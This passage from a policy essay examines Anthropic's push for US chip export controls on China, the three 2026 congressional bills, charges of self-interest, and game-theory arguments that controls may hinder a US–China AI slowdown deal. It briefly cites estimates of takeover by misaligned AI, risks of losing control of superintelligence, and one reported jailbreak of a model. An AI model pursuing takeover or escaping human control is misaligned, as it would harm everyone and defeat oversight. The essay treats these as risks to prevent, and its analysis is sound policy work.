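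Greenblatt accepted that a lead can make AI safer and argued mostly about how large it must be. He put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, and thought it would still be perhaps 20% if Anthropic were three months ahead. A lead of two or three years, used well for safety, would reduce the risk substantially, but he did not expect a lead that long. These are one person's guesses, but the gap between three months and three years matters to Amodei's argument, because a lead big enough to keep China behind may be much too small to make AI safe.

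Greenblatt also described how a country could use an advantage in chips. It could use only as much compute as its rival on making AI more capable, and put the rest into safety. But he thought the best time to slow down may be when AI systems take over AI research, and that progress by then could be so fast that cutting the compute for that research to a fifth or a tenth would not gain much calendar time. He also doubted that anyone would have a meaningful lead to use if either side can steal the other's models.

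In his newsletter post *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls and endorsed his comparison of selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. But he did not think an "aggressively adversarial framing" would lead to good outcomes, and he objected that Amodei had affirmed his commitment to racing. On this he said he broadly agreed with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for the forecast *AI 2027*, and with Greenblatt.

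Mowshowitz's most useful complaint is that Amodei did not even propose building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. He suspected that Amodei felt unable to propose it publicly. Someone who thinks a slowdown is unworkable today, but that later evidence might justify one, has good reason to want that capacity ready, because otherwise nobody may be able to act on the evidence when it comes.

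Mowshowitz also quoted Harlan Stewart, another critic, who thought Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company wrote that, until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, it should assume AI might be very hard to make safe. Now Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before he would support strong measures. The earlier statement was about how Anthropic should act and the later one is mostly about what governments should impose on everyone, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But the change matters for the buffer, because under the 2023 rule a leader would slow down unless it had good reason to think its systems were safe.

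In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Shakeel Hashim argued that the essay's remedies were too slow and far too timid for its warnings. Kahn's headline, by contrast, had recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei wanted to begin with laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, and to add binding rules once there was evidence to justify them. He thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, but Hashim pointed out that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and California did not pass SB 53, a disclosure law of this kind, until September 2025.

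Slow legislation is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which relies on law to make competing American companies use their lead for safety. If a relatively light law takes nearly three years, a two-year lead could run out before the rules for using it are in place. Amodei might blame politicians, since he complains in the essay that American policymakers have largely rejected both export controls and modest regulation because there is so much money in AI. That may be true, but it is also a reason to doubt that they would use a lead well.

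### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made the case as a company on 14 May 2026, in a policy paper titled *2028*. The paper estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of China's, and argues that Washington could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acts soon. Most of its reasons for wanting such a lead concern repression and military power, but it also repeats Amodei's point that a close race discourages careful testing and regulation.

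Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release models for anyone to download, which lets users remove any safeguards.

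This is good evidence that somebody should worry about Chinese models. But a lead only postpones the day when a dangerous one appears on the internet, and the delay is useful only if people prepare during it. The best example is in the same paper. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. With its help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Here a lead made people safer because defenders got the tool first. But nobody slowed research down, so the example supports being ahead more than it supports using a lead to slow down.

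Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has nothing comparable to the newest ones until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, which makes the United States a more attractive ally and strengthens the group of countries that sets the rules. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the gap by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI across poorer countries, and Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure.

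The American lead is still growing in the first scenario, which is supposed to be the safe one. That matches the last row of the table, where the leader keeps all the time it gains. A leader could slow down and still pull away, but only if controls slowed China even more. At half pace, the leader would need China to fall below half its former speed. Anthropic uses "breathing room" to mean time for democracies to set rules and norms. It recommends closing the loopholes, stopping distillation and promoting American AI abroad, none of which would require American companies to use the lead for safety.

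Anthropic's hopes for norms rest on the claim that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape how everyone develops and uses it. This is plausible for countries that buy American AI, since they get American safeguards with it. It is less clear why it would be true of Chinese developers, who would be building their own models with whatever chips they had.

For China itself, Anthropic supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts, and it thinks they will go best while the United States has a large advantage. In the first scenario, that advantage gives Washington "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. Amodei had told ChinaTalk something similar a year earlier. He thought an American lead would last two years at most, so he expected the world to need some form of international governance eventually, and he wanted the United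 States to negotiate it "from a place of strength". He added that the plan was not to crush America's adversaries, and that China could rent American models while the companies running them blocked military uses.

In 2025, though, Amodei expected any real breakthrough with China to come from proof that AI endangered everyone. The 2028 paper puts more weight on American superiority. Shared danger would give both governments a reason to slow down. American superiority gives Beijing a reason to make concessions but gives Washington no reason to slow down, and a growing lead might make American leaders less willing to accept limits.

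## What Anthropic asked for, and what Washington did

Any lead gained through chip controls depends on rules that only the US government can write, and Anthropic has lobbied for them since early 2025. The Trump administration granted Anthropic's most specific request within about six weeks, then reversed the decision three months later. The administration also scrapped the worldwide rule that Anthropic most wanted to keep, and then allowed Nvidia to sell China a better chip.

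### The requests of spring 2025

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic answered a White House call for ideas on a national AI Action Plan, and four of its recommendations concerned chips. Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell in China without a licence. Anthropic conceded that the H20 was weak at initial training, but it was very good at generating text, which reasoning models do in huge quantities while they learn.

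Two more recommendations concerned the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 to govern AI chip sales worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers. Those in Tier 1 could buy almost freely. Combs, in *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, lists 18 places in this tier, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Most of the world, including India, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, was in Tier 2 and faced caps on chip imports. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela made up Tier 3, which had the strictest limits.

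A buyer in a Tier 2 country could order just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and the order did not count towards the country's cap. Anthropic feared that smugglers would split large purchases into small ones, as it explained in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). Thirty shell companies that each placed one such order could buy about 51,000 chips, roughly the number DeepSeek reportedly owned, for $1.2 billion. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold but left the number to the officials who decide which firms go on the Entity List.

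Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Each country would promise to align its export controls with America's, act against smuggling, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. The Diffusion Rule already allowed such agreements but did not require these countries to sign them.

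The last request was more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security to enforce the rules. Here the administration agreed, at least in principle, and asked Congress that year to increase the Bureau's budget substantially.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, repeated most of these requests and proposed letting Tier 2 countries that signed agreements buy more chips. Anthropic praised the government for having restricted the H20. Its main request was that officials not pause the Diffusion Rule while they revised it. Companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May, and Chinese firms were stockpiling chips. They had ordered 1.3 million H20s, for $16 billion, before the restriction on that chip.

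Some of the evidence in this submission is weaker than Anthropic made it sound. Anthropic credited export controls with slowing Chinese companies, whose training compute was growing threefold a year, compared with fivefold at American ones. But the slowdown began in late 2021, before the first sweeping controls on AI chips in October 2022. The controls may have prolonged the slowdown, but something else started it, perhaps the earlier measures against Huawei.

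Anthropic also compared chips by computing power per watt, and found that Huawei's newest had half as much as Nvidia's. But electricity is the input China has most of. Anthropic's head of national security told the Senate later that year that China had added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Speed is therefore a better comparison, and by the submission's figures, Nvidia's chip does about three times as many calculations per second as Huawei's.

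### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule burdened American companies and demoted dozens of friendly countries to a second tier. Microsoft and Nvidia had lobbied against the rule for months. Combs heard similar complaints from a representative of a Tier 2 government, who said American officials "had no idea" the country was one of the largest hubs for data centres.

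The caps and the 1,700-chip threshold ended with the rule. Agreements between governments continued in a different form, because the administration preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time. That May it was already considering an exemption for the Emirates through a deal involving Nvidia. From Anthropic's point of view this was probably backwards, because it had wanted licensing everywhere, with agreements as a way for countries to earn more chips. Countries that can already buy the chips they need have little reason to make commitments in exchange for them.

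In July the administration also reversed itself on the H20 and let Nvidia resume sales. Anthropic objected in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the day the White House released the plan. Anthropic strongly agreed with the plan that denying adversaries advanced compute was a matter of national security. It argued that the H20 was valuable because of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its memory, which limits how fast it can run a trained model. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth, and Huawei could not make enough chips.

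Supporters of the sales hoped that Chinese developers would come to depend on American chips. Anthropic answered that Beijing would pursue self-reliance whatever it could buy. If that is right, selling H20s gives China compute while it has too little and brings the United States no lasting benefit. But it also means that a ban would not stop China from building its own chips.

### Chinese-owned customers and the H200

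Amodei had imagined China renting American models. But Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies whose majority owners were based there or in another restricted region, wherever the companies operated, so a Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent could no longer use Claude for any purpose.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, explained the ban to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said that Chinese companies had been setting up foreign subsidiaries to get American AI, and that Chinese law could force those companies to share data and cooperate with the security services. Anthropic also did not want Claude to help Chinese platforms win customers around the world. Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider applying similar limits to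 every American developer.

Chhabra spoke mainly about hardware. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers produced perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He praised the administration for refusing to let Nvidia sell China its newest generation of chips, Blackwell, and asked it to refuse the H200 as well, which was one generation older. He thought allowing H200 sales would come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

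He called chipmaking equipment America's "most durable leverage", because a buyer can stockpile or smuggle chips but would struggle to copy a full set of the machines that make them. He wanted American allies to match American restrictions on this equipment, and Chinese chip factories to lose access to foreign parts and repairs.

The next day Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump to discuss export controls. Huang told reporters afterwards that he was unsure whether China would accept the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Within a week Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chip, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). In January 2026 the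 Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with a case-by-case review.

A week later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared the decision with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He repeated it that month in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The comparison is overstated, since a chip is not a weapon and Chinese companies would have used many H200s for chatbots and advertising. A closer parallel would be the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which have civilian uses but which governments control because they can also produce material for weapons. Even that parallel works only for someone who shares Amodei's view of how powerful AI will become and how soon.

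### Washington controls Anthropic's own models

Anthropic's March 2025 letter had also asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's own most advanced models. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports the account that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave that October. He said the government had discovered that somebody had jailbroken a model (got around its safeguards), that Anthropic refused to pull it back, and that the controls followed within two hours. This is one official's account, and his department no longer works with Anthropic. The government has since lifted the controls.

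When asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael said they were. The executive branch can therefore also use a tool that Anthropic wanted used against China to penalize companies at home, and it can do so faster than a company can argue its case.

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, drew a different lesson in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He argues that loose controls let dangerous technology reach adversaries, but overly strict ones push buyers towards foreign suppliers, who then improve. He thinks this happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. He sees no clearly right answer, but he compares the competition to a marathon and thinks running faster has always worked better than tripping the other runner. Amodei prefers to slow the rival because going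 faster leaves less time for safety. Reinsch doesn't address that reason in the column, though he accepts that uncontrolled access to AI is dangerous.

### Three bills and a resignation

A president can impose controls in two hours and can lift them almost as quickly, as Trump did with those on the H20 chip. Supporters of three bills in Congress want to write the controls into law so they last. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put all three into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

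Much of the technology industry objected too. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, wrote to the House and Senate Armed Services committees at the start of September, asking them to take the bills out. It argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets. Anthropic supports all three bills and quit ITI over the letter, as Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. ITI replied that its members broadly agreed that the bills would undermine American technology. But the bills had support from both parties and from conservative groups such as Heritage Action.

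Negotiators changed some of the terms during the autumn. The table compares the terms as of 4 December 2026 with what Anthropic had asked for. The terms come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

| Bill | Main terms | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restricts remote use of chips in foreign data centres | Refuse the H200 as well as Blackwell; end remote access |
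| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips sent abroad | Track exported chips |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; gives allies 150 days to align their rules | Allied controls as strict as America's; no foreign servicing for Chinese factories |

The OVERWATCH Act falls short of Anthropic's request. It would put into law the ban on Blackwell sales that the administration already had in December 2025, but H200 sales would stay legal unless Congress blocked a licence within 30 days. If Trump signed the bill this month, the ban could lapse after 18 months, in mid-2028. That is short by Anthropic's reckoning, because the company's hopeful scenario for 2028 has China without comparable models until 2029 or 2030. ITI called 18 months "an eternity" in September, although Curi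 described the period at the time as a review before any licence rather than a ban.

The MATCH Act is also weaker than Chhabra wanted. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, which helps explain the resistance. Since Anthropic considers equipment the most durable leverage, this concession may matter more than the one on chips.

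The bills' chances improved sharply in November, when Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean Nvidia customer, became a scandal. Journalists had questioned whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Huang says he did not believe the company was doing so and never gave the executive confidential information. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

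On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the three bills for the first time, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. As of 5 December Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of Brookings, who thinks Trump would have to sign it because he wants the military spending. Earlier on the day of Scott's hearing, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%.

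Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence, Faisal reports, and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### The charge of self-interest

In its April 2025 submission, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these claims, saying American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales". Combs traced both stories and found them real but almost irrelevant. Customs officers had caught one woman with 202 ordinary Intel processors in a fake bump, and the lobsters had been packed with 70 graphics cards.

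Another of Anthropic's examples is also weak. It called 53,000 chips smuggled through South Korea a major operation, but they were worth $12 million, or about $226 each, so they can't have been comparable to H100s. Its strongest case was a Singaporean prosecution over $390 million of servers, which Anthropic linked to DeepSeek. Anthropic has turned out to be right about smuggling in general. Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

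In June 2025 Huang said that Amodei thought AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei angrily denied. That October David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it. Sacks was talking mainly about American safety laws, but Anthropic would also gain from chip controls, because Chinese developers compete with it, often with cheap or free models. In its April 2025 submission, Anthropic complained that American developers could not get enough chips, and chips that Nvidia can't sell to China might go to American companies instead. And if Congress extended the company's ban on Chinese-owned customers to the whole industry, Anthropic's rivals would lose those sales too.

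Anthropic's main reply is that its position has cost it revenue. Chhabra told senators that the September 2025 ban put national security ahead of the company's near-term profit, and in February 2026 Amodei estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. But the ban also protects Anthropic's business by making it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude, which Anthropic accuses several of them of doing through fraudulent accounts. Better evidence of sincerity may be that Amodei attacked the H200 sales two months after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

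The company has also had to deny wanting to suppress open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download. A ban on them would help Anthropic against both American and Chinese competitors, since it sells access to its model without releasing the weights. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*, reports that Amodei rejected the accusation on 27 July, saying that he opposed selling chips to China and did not oppose open models. But according to Curi, Anthropic was the only major company that did not directly sign an industry letter supporting open models that month. Nvidia benefits from open models, because people need chips to run them. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate, Huang called open models important to America's "freedom to innovate".

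Nvidia has a larger and more direct financial stake in the dispute than Anthropic does, and neither company's motives can settle whether the controls work. But Anthropic's motives matter for the idea of a buffer. Keeping chips from China holds back Anthropic's competitors at a cost it has so far found bearable, while slowing down would put its growth at risk. It therefore has a much stronger commercial reason to want a lead than to use one to slow down.

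## The case that controls make an agreement harder

Advocates of a US–China agreement to slow AI can accept that chip controls leave China with less compute and still think the controls are a mistake, on the grounds that they hurt the chances of an agreement. The controls could do this in several ways. Some depend on China replacing the chips it can't buy, and others do more harm the better the controls work.

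### A precaution that looks like an attack

Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma, the subject of a well-known 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. One state tries to protect itself, for example by building a fort near a border. Its neighbour can't tell whether the fort is for defence or to support an invasion, so it arms too. Both end up less safe, though neither wanted a fight.

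Chip controls fit this pattern closely. Amodei describes them as a way to buy time for careful work, but officials in Beijing can't see his intentions, and his writing gives them reason to worry. The Cairo Review notes that his late 2024 essay proposed a coalition of democracies that would use AI to "achieve robust military superiority". Washington announced the first sweeping controls in October 2022 without asking China for any limit on AI in return.

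Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the dilemma to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If governments believe that whoever builds it first could dominate the world, each has to fear the other's progress even when the other means no harm. A race could then end in an American defeat, a war, or an AI that nobody controls. Rendall et al. don't think China is visibly racing yet, and they worry that Washington will "goad Beijing" into it. They say little about chip controls but treat the permission to sell H200s as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture. By that reasoning, the ban Anthropic wants would be evidence of a racing posture.

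Two of the three had made the connection more directly a year earlier, in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They argue that a country racing to build it will refuse to slow down and will try to slow its rivals. Anthropic wants to slow China so that the US has time to be careful, but from Beijing that policy looks much the same as a racing country's.

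They show why this matters with a simple game in which each country either races or holds back, and each outcome has a score for each country.

| Outcome for one country | Score as advocates of racing see it | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final score |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

Under the advocates' scores for each outcome, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score a mutual race lower because haste makes catastrophe more likely. They also score racing alone lower, because a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, so the leader might never gain dominance. They score mutual restraint higher because cooperation could reduce the dangers of AI without adding to the risk of war.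 These changes turn the game into a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which a country does best to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, and to race if it doesn't.

Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. On the revised scores, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better when p is above one third. On the advocates' scores, holding back is worth 3p and racing 2 + 2p, so racing is better whatever p is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean only the order of the scores to count, so the one-third threshold is just an illustration. But on the revised scores, controls could do harm by lowering Beijing's estimate of American restraint. If the estimate fell from 40% to 30%, racing would become China's better choice, although nothing about AI had changed.

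This result depends mostly on the choice of scores, which assumes that leaders are afraid of losing control of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also treats the race as a trust dilemma and gives an example of how cooperation can break down. In the example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. Controls could also change the scores in the other direction by reducing what China can gain from racing, which is the main argument in their favour.

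The dilemma is most worrying if China isn't already racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents a good deal of evidence that it isn't. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The state has not gathered the country's compute into one project. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

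But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese companies, since they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, China may be holding back partly because it can't get the chips, and selling them might start the race that coordination advocates fear. The same evidence therefore fits both sides, and we can't tell which is right without knowing what Beijing would do with plenty of compute.

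### What a larger lead does to a deal

Some advocates of a joint pause think Beijing would accept only an equal one. Official Chinese history teaches that foreign powers humiliated the country for a century because it was technologically backward, so these advocates doubt that any Chinese leader would sign a treaty keeping China behind in AI. If they are right, a pause would have to set the same limit on AI capabilities for both countries. The United States would have to stop and let China catch up, or give up some of its own capabilities.

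The larger the US lead, the more Washington would give up in an agreement. If the lead were the 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, rather than six, Washington would be giving up two years of advantage to a government it distrusts. This effect grows as the controls succeed, so it doesn't depend on them leaking or backfiring. It also makes American politicians, rather than Chinese ones, less willing to agree.

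Cold War history partly supports this objection. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. But they had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963, when America was well ahead. That treaty left the American arsenal as it was, whereas an equal ceiling on AI would not preserve the American lead. So the objection is serious for an agreement to stop AI development at the same level, but much weaker for one in which both countries adopt the same safety tests and the United States stays ahead.

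A large lead might also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman reason that if China can steal American research, the lead will disappear, and if it can't, China may use force before the lead becomes decisive. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid both. China might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but that is difficult when a project needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would have to be so close that the United States had no buffer. On this argument, a lead large enough to give Amodei the buffer he wants would also be large enough to risk provoking an attack.

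Bauschard makes the same point, writing that an overwhelming lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Paul Triolo, who wrote the Cairo Review article, worries most about Taiwan and its chip factories. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They think governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another one over activity that looks harmless. The danger would rise sharply if AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Those doubts don't help Amodei much, though, because his own case for controls assumes that a temporary lead in AI could decide the balance of power. If Chinese leaders come to believe him, they have a reason to act before that happens.

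### Chips that China makes for itself

Companies that can't rely on a foreign part can redesign their products to do without it, which specialists call "design-out". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study's warning that design-out could make semiconductor controls less effective over time. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin writes that as the two countries' industries separate, the United States will have "less leverage for future negotiations". Graylin is an honorary fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis and spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

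America could also lose a way to monitor an agreement. If the two governments agreed to cap the compute in any one training run, each would need to know how many chips the other had and how they were being used. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, and its engineers could build in functions that report where a chip is or how hard it is working. Washington would have neither source of information about chips that Huawei made for Chinese customers.

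Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this argument in a footnote to *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, his ChinAI reply to Anthropic's paper on 2028. He welcomes the company's wish to work with China on safety but thinks tighter chip controls will undermine that cooperation, particularly if on-chip verification turns out to be useful. He allows that the controls might still be worthwhile, but objects that Anthropic doesn't acknowledge the tradeoff.

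Some verification researchers think export controls could help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking AI chips now and expand export controls to prepare for a future agreement, while accepting that this could speed up China's own chip supply. One reason for the controls is that a treaty is easier to check if fewer countries and data centre operators have the chips.

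American chips may also be poor tools for monitoring an agreement, because Beijing doesn't trust them. In 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged capability in its chips, which Nvidia said did not exist. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected the episode to strengthen China's push for self-sufficiency whether or not the allegation was true. The Chip Security Act's tracking of exported chips would probably add to the suspicion, because the US would be imposing the monitoring without China's agreement.

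Selling more chips might not restore China's dependence on them. According to Graylin, after Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing still made its companies get approval to buy them. If China wants its own chips regardless, the controls are responsible for only part of the lost leverage. This loss of leverage is also the least likely of the proposed obstacles to an agreement to arise if the controls work as intended, because Chinese developers will still want foreign chips as long as restrictions on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei's output low. Graylin concedes that the equipment controls have had some near-term effect and that the Chinese alternatives are one to two generations behind.

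How much this matters therefore depends on when AI becomes decisive. Ding thinks electricity, which took decades to change armies and economies, is a better guide than Anthropic's two-year forecasts. If AI takes that long, an independent Chinese chip industry would be a serious drawback of the controls. But a reader of his newsletter objected that he hardly considers whether AI could speed up its own development, and Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already show the early stages of that. If the two countries need an agreement within the next few years, it matters much less that China might stop needing American chips in the 2030s.

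### Retaliation and suspicion

Triolo reports that by May 2025 China had retaliated against chip controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which carmakers and many other foreign manufacturers need. Even successful controls leave China this option and give it more reason to use it. He also reports that US blacklisting of several leading Chinese AI organisations had damaged ordinary contact between researchers by making it harder for those organisations to take part in international conferences.

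Beijing may also come to see AI safety itself as a way to contain China, which would make an agreement even harder. In September 2026 a column in Jewish World Review described a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back the country's technology. The columnist linked this to Washington's use of "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. In a July speech, President Xi said that AI must always stay under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Chinese officials who agree that AI is dangerous may therefore still doubt an American proposal to limit it.

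Some cooperation has continued despite such suspicion. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) mentions the chip controls as one influence on US–China cooperation, but finds that a good deal of joint academic work and some joint industrial work continued while the governments cooperated little.

### Leverage, trust and the first offer

The pause advocates' most developed argument is that a deal needs both leverage and trust. The United States already has a great deal of leverage over China because of its power in the world, but neither government trusts the other's intentions. On this view, tighter chip controls add to leverage the United States already has and further reduce trust.

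Supporters of the controls reply that China will agree to pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing. They compare the controls to weapons, which a state gives up as part of a treaty rather than beforehand. They also think the controls, which date from 2022, have already done most of their diplomatic damage, and that lifting them would give China more compute without earning its forgiveness.

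The pause advocates answer that reversing a hostile step damages trust less than continuing it, even if never taking it would have been best. They compare this with President Trump's tariffs. Asset prices fell when he announced them and partly recovered when he partly reversed them, although investors knew he might change his mind again. The comparison is weak, because an investor only has to guess next month's tariffs, while a government signing a treaty has to guess what its rival will do for years. The history of US–China relations is better evidence that trust can recover, though slowly. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, and the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations about half a century later, in 2000.

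The same people propose that Washington start instead by offering China an international framework for regulating AI, and impose or keep controls only if China refuses. Washington should say openly that the controls are a response to the refusal, as Western governments do when they tie sanctions on Russia to its war against Ukraine. A penalty is useful in bargaining only if the other side knows how to end it. Washington justified the 2022 controls on military and human-rights grounds, so no Chinese promise about AI safety would have addressed them.

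Some people who hope for an agreement disagree, arguing that only a president could carry out the two steps in order. Everybody else has to support or oppose controls without knowing which strategy the government will follow, and they may think an agreement unlikely. Without an agreement, controls would help by giving American companies some slack to use for safety. It is also unclear whether easing controls without getting anything in return would bring an agreement closer. Waiting for a government that wants one could also do harm.

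Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed or kept controls in order to win a pause, which is a problem for both sides' arguments. Advocates of an agreement conclude that leverage is of little use when nobody intends to use it for a deal. But a plan to offer a deal first also requires a government that wants one, and it would have been easier to follow in 2022 than now, when the controls exist. Washington could still leave the controls in place and announce what China would have to do to end them. That would answer the objection about giving away an advantage for nothing, but not the doubt that this government wants such a deal. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the relationship between the two countries' AI dialogue and the chip controls among the issues that still need attention.

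Some forms of cooperation need less trust. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Neither side wanted the other to have an accident. The United States and China likewise each have an interest in the other not losing control of an AI, so they could still share safety research under chip controls, even if the controls ruled out an equal ceiling on capabilities.

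### What the race is for

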